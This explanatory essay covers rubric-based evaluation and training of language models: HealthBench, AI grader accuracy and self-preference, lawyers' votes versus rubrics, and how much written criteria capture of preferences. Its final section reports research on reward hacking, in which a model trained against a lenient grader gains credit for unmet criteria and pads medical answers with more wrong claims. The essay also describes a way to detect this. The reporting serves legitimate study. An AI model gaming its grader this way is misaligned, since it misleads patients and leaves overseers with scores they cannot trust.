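OpenAI's HealthBench uses rubrics to test medical advice. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, about 48,000 in total. An AI grader then checks which criteria an answer meets.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort these criteria by type. About 76% of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and only 22.5% to criteria that reward it for being correct or avoiding a fault.

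Because the physicians don't read the answers, the scores depend on the grader's accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three recent AI graders with human graders in medicine and science. The AI graders scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure that weights recognising met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 100. That is within the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench and a similar test. Cheaper graders can be much worse. GPT-4o-mini matched the majority verdict of the three recent graders on 83% of medical criteria, and a small Qwen model matched it on 62%, mostly because it marked unmet criteria as met.

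A rubric doesn't stop an AI grader from favouring its own writing either. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) wrote five criteria for feedback on students' programming answers, such as pointing out a flaw without revealing the solution. They found that an AI grader using these criteria scored its own feedback higher than human experts did.

### Turning rubric scores into a reward

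A developer can train a model on a rubric by using the rubric score in place of the reward model's prediction. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the model in training wrote 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o-mini graded them. Training then made answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely and the others less likely. In the best-performing version, the grader was given all the criteria and returned one overall score from 1 to 10 for each answer, which was used instead of a sum of the criteria's weights.

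Compared with training on a 1–10 score given without a rubric, this produced relative gains of up to 31% in the HealthBench score and up to 7% in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A smaller experiment, with training on some HealthBench questions and testing on 1,000 others, helps show where the improvement came from.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader's 1–10 score | 23.9% |
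| Grader's 1–10 score, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and the two together added 12. The human-written rubrics did no better than those an AI wrote from a reference answer. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from giving the grader something specific to check, whoever wrote it.

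None of these comparisons involved a model trained on human votes, so they don't show that rubrics are better than votes. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench test, so a model could have raised its test score by learning what this grader accepts. The gain on the multiple-choice test is smaller but doesn't have this problem, because those questions have fixed answers.

### Lawyers try both methods

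*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with pairwise votes, using the same group of experts for both. The 30 tasks, which included drafting questions for jurors and a checklist for a stock purchase, came from a collection by Harvey, a legal AI company. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

The quality of a legal memo is hard to establish independently, so the researchers tried to build differences in quality into the outputs. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. They generated 50 versions per level for each task.

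The 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, alternated between the methods from task to task. On a rubric task, a lawyer scored one output from each level. On a comparison task, the lawyer saw three such outputs two at a time and chose the better of each pair. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise votes in total.

| Measure | Pairwise votes | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
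| Comparisons that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Votes recovered the intended order better than rubric scores and took about 40% as long. The first row is the fairer measure of one lawyer's judgement, with tied rubric scores counting as half. The second row shows a larger gap because it pools all the lawyers on a task. About 17 votes compared each pair of levels on each task, and by Condorcet's theorem a majority of 17 voters who are each right 66.9% of the time is right about 93% of the time. The pooled votes put 91% of the pairs in the intended order. Pooling helps the rubric scores much less because individual rubric scores are so close to chance.

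The rubrics did badly mainly because they rarely distinguished between the levels. Yang and colleagues found that two outputs from different levels received the same score on a single criterion about three quarters of the time. All three outputs came from a strong model, which may have covered most of the required content even when it wrote at the lowest level. A rubric could still be good for identifying memos that omit a crucial clause, but this experiment wasn't designed to test that.

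### How much of the result is length?

The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so always choosing the longer text would have matched the intended order far better than the lawyers' choices did.

To investigate this, Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the lower-level outputs that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their comparisons with the new versions. They chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

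If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, we can separate the two effects:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Here $L$ is the part of the preference associated with length and $Q$ is the rest. Solving the equations gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so about two thirds of the preference for excellent outputs was associated with length. At equal length, the lawyers would choose the excellent output about 57% of the time, not much better than the rubrics' 54.2%. Reversing the lengths might also lower the rubric scores, but the researchers didn't test this.

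This makes the advantage of votes less certain than the main results suggest. It doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because the rewritten outputs may have become better as well as longer.

In the constructed levels, all six qualities rose and fell together, but a real memo may be thorough and imprecise. Only AI graders judged outputs with mixed qualities. The intended order of the levels might also be wrong in places. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, it gave the higher levels more points for good features but also deducted more for faults, and the two nearly cancelled out. If the longer outputs really contained more errors, the deductions were justified.

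Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher level 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The most senior group had just seven members, so the difference could be due to chance. The senior lawyers may also have wanted something different from a memo, such as brevity.

The same lawyers, judging the same kinds of output, came closer to the intended order when they chose the better output than when they scored outputs against a rubric. Because these voters were experts, the results don't show that a crowd's votes are better than an expert rubric. But rubric scores also show which points an output missed, which a developer needs to know to fix it.

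### How much of a preference can criteria capture?

One possible reason for the lawyers' results is that they recognise qualities that are hard to put into a rubric. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much written criteria miss about people's preferences. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts from coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements come from real decisions rather than answers given for a study.

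The researchers divide the judgements into three kinds. Community votes combine many people's reactions, such as upvotes on a story or citations of a paper. In gatekeepers' verdicts, someone accepts or rejects each submission, as when a conference accepts a paper or an examiner grants a patent. In expert selections, editors or judges pick the best from a pool, for example to award a prize.

For each of 42 prediction tasks, the researchers built a model that used only explicit criteria. Some criteria were simple programs, such as a check on whether code passes its tests. Others were written descriptions, such as "no stumbles read aloud", which a language model applied to each text. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the same judgements from both the full texts and the criteria scores. The articulability gap is the amount by which this second model predicts better, and it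 measures the predictable part of a preference that the criteria miss.

They measure prediction by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a text people preferred above one they didn't, where 0.5 is guesswork. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For upvotes on Reddit stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. Relative to a baseline of 0.5, the criteria achieved about 57% of the full model's gain (0.165 of 0.292).

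The researchers report that criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and 61 to 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Individual tasks varied more, with gaps of up to 28% in coding and 26% in mathematics.

The gap between the predictable preference and the part that written criteria captured was smallest for expert selections and largest for community votes. This difference was large in fiction, where lists of the best stories showed no gap, which fits the detailed reasons that the MFA-trained readers gave for their choices. It was small in academia, where criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference for prizes, 61% for acceptances and 58% for citations. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation 0.46).

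Expert selections were often the hardest to predict by any method, so criteria may predict them poorly even though the criteria captured a large share of what was predictable. The gap would also exclude anything prize judges value that the full model failed to learn.

How well each criterion predicts preference also depends on whose preference it is. The ranking of criteria by how well they predict citations has a correlation of only 0.47 with the ranking by how well they predict prizes. A rubric based on the features of highly cited papers would therefore be only a rough guide to what prize committees choose.

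### What is lost by selecting on criteria alone

Spangher and colleagues next looked at groups of texts in which people had preferred some over others, such as competing answers to one question. Each model selected one text from each group, and the researchers counted how often it was one that people had preferred. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. Its largest advantage was 17 percentage points, in predicting highly cited papers. For story upvotes, the advantage was six points. When the two models selected different papers, the full model's selection was the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as that of the criteria-based model.

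These figures measure a drop in agreement with people's choices, which isn't necessarily a drop in quality. The full model was trained directly on such choices, so we would expect it to learn what is currently popular as well as what is good.

In another test, language models wrote 18 responses to each prompt, and the researchers added any human responses they had. The full model's top-scoring response ranked around the 70th percentile by the criteria, and the criteria's top-scoring response ranked around the 60th percentile by the full model. In fiction, the criteria favoured rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. The researchers didn't ask readers which stories they preferred or train a model on either score.

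### Taste, popularity or confounding?

The gap between the criteria and the full model could reflect taste that people share but find hard to explain, though part of it may be missing knowledge of other texts. Two people looked for common features in texts that the full model rated higher than the criteria did. In 62% of these texts, they noticed a quality of the writing itself, such as clarity or a twist, and in 22% they noticed one that depends on comparison with other texts, such as novelty. People can name these qualities, but a grader that reads one story at a time can't easily tell whether the story's idea is new, whereas the full model has learned from thousands of others.

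Popularity is another possible explanation, since community votes had the largest gaps. A model that reads only the text can learn which subjects attract attention. One of the texts with a large gap was a press release titled "Target Addresses Firearms in Stores", which probably interested journalists because of its subject rather than its prose. Luck alone can't create a gap, because the model can't predict which of two equally good stories happened to get early votes.

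Spangher and colleagues tried to rule out confounding, in which the full model relies on clues unrelated to the work's merits. They removed or adjusted for features such as topic, venue and year (43 to 57 of them for the judgements of academic papers). They also tested whether the gap came from weak graders, badly worded criteria or too few criteria, and concluded that fixing these could not close it.

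For story upvotes, removing more and more spurious features lowered the full model's AUC from 0.79 towards an estimated limit of 0.73. The estimated limit for the criteria was 0.668, so the gap between the two would shrink from about 0.13 to 0.06. Which features are spurious is also debatable. If readers upvote horror stories more than other stories, that could be a confounder or part of their taste.

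The missing part is probably a mixture of all three, and this study doesn't show how much each contributes. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it is tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge people have but can't put into words. The criteria came from automated searches and a collection of existing guidelines, not from rubrics that experts wrote for the study, so experts who set out to describe their own standards might close more of the gap. One way to separate taste from popularity would be to show experts and general readers the two models' favourites without votes or names, and ask which they prefer.

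### How models exploit rubrics

A model can exploit a rubric much as it can exploit votes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, the same three parts used to describe votes above.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the results. This let them study two separate problems: graders that credit criteria an answer doesn't meet, and rubrics that omit something important.

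With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score kept rising while the score from the three stronger graders levelled off. At the first check, all three rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit, and by the end of training they rejected 65%. The HealthBench score peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain, a case of overoptimisation. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them.

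According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a grader that is equally lenient with every answer raises its score curve by a constant, so leniency can't explain why one grader's scores rise while another's fall. When the two curves diverge this way, the model must have changed its answers in ways that only one grader rewards.

GPT-OSS-120B made far fewer mistakes, and its share of wrongly credited criteria didn't grow during training. But the trained model still seems to have got worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover. The three stronger graders preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of the medical questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them.

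On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. This is probably because about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something. The model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. It is much easier for a rubric writer to list the facts an answer should contain than to list all the ways it could mislead.

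All the judges in this experiment were AI systems, and the researchers trained only one model in each setting, so doctors might see a smaller decline or none. With the better grader, the model's HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training, even though the judges without rubrics rated its later answers as worse. Gunjal and colleagues' gains on HealthBench could likewise include some longer answers that meet more criteria without being better overall.

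Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second grader. It compares how likely the model is to write the same answers with and without the rubric in its instructions. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria, and in their experiments it stopped shrinking at about the time the stronger graders' scores stopped improving. A developer can use this check to decide when to stop training, but finding what the rubric leaves out requires people to compare answers from before and after training without looking at the rubric.
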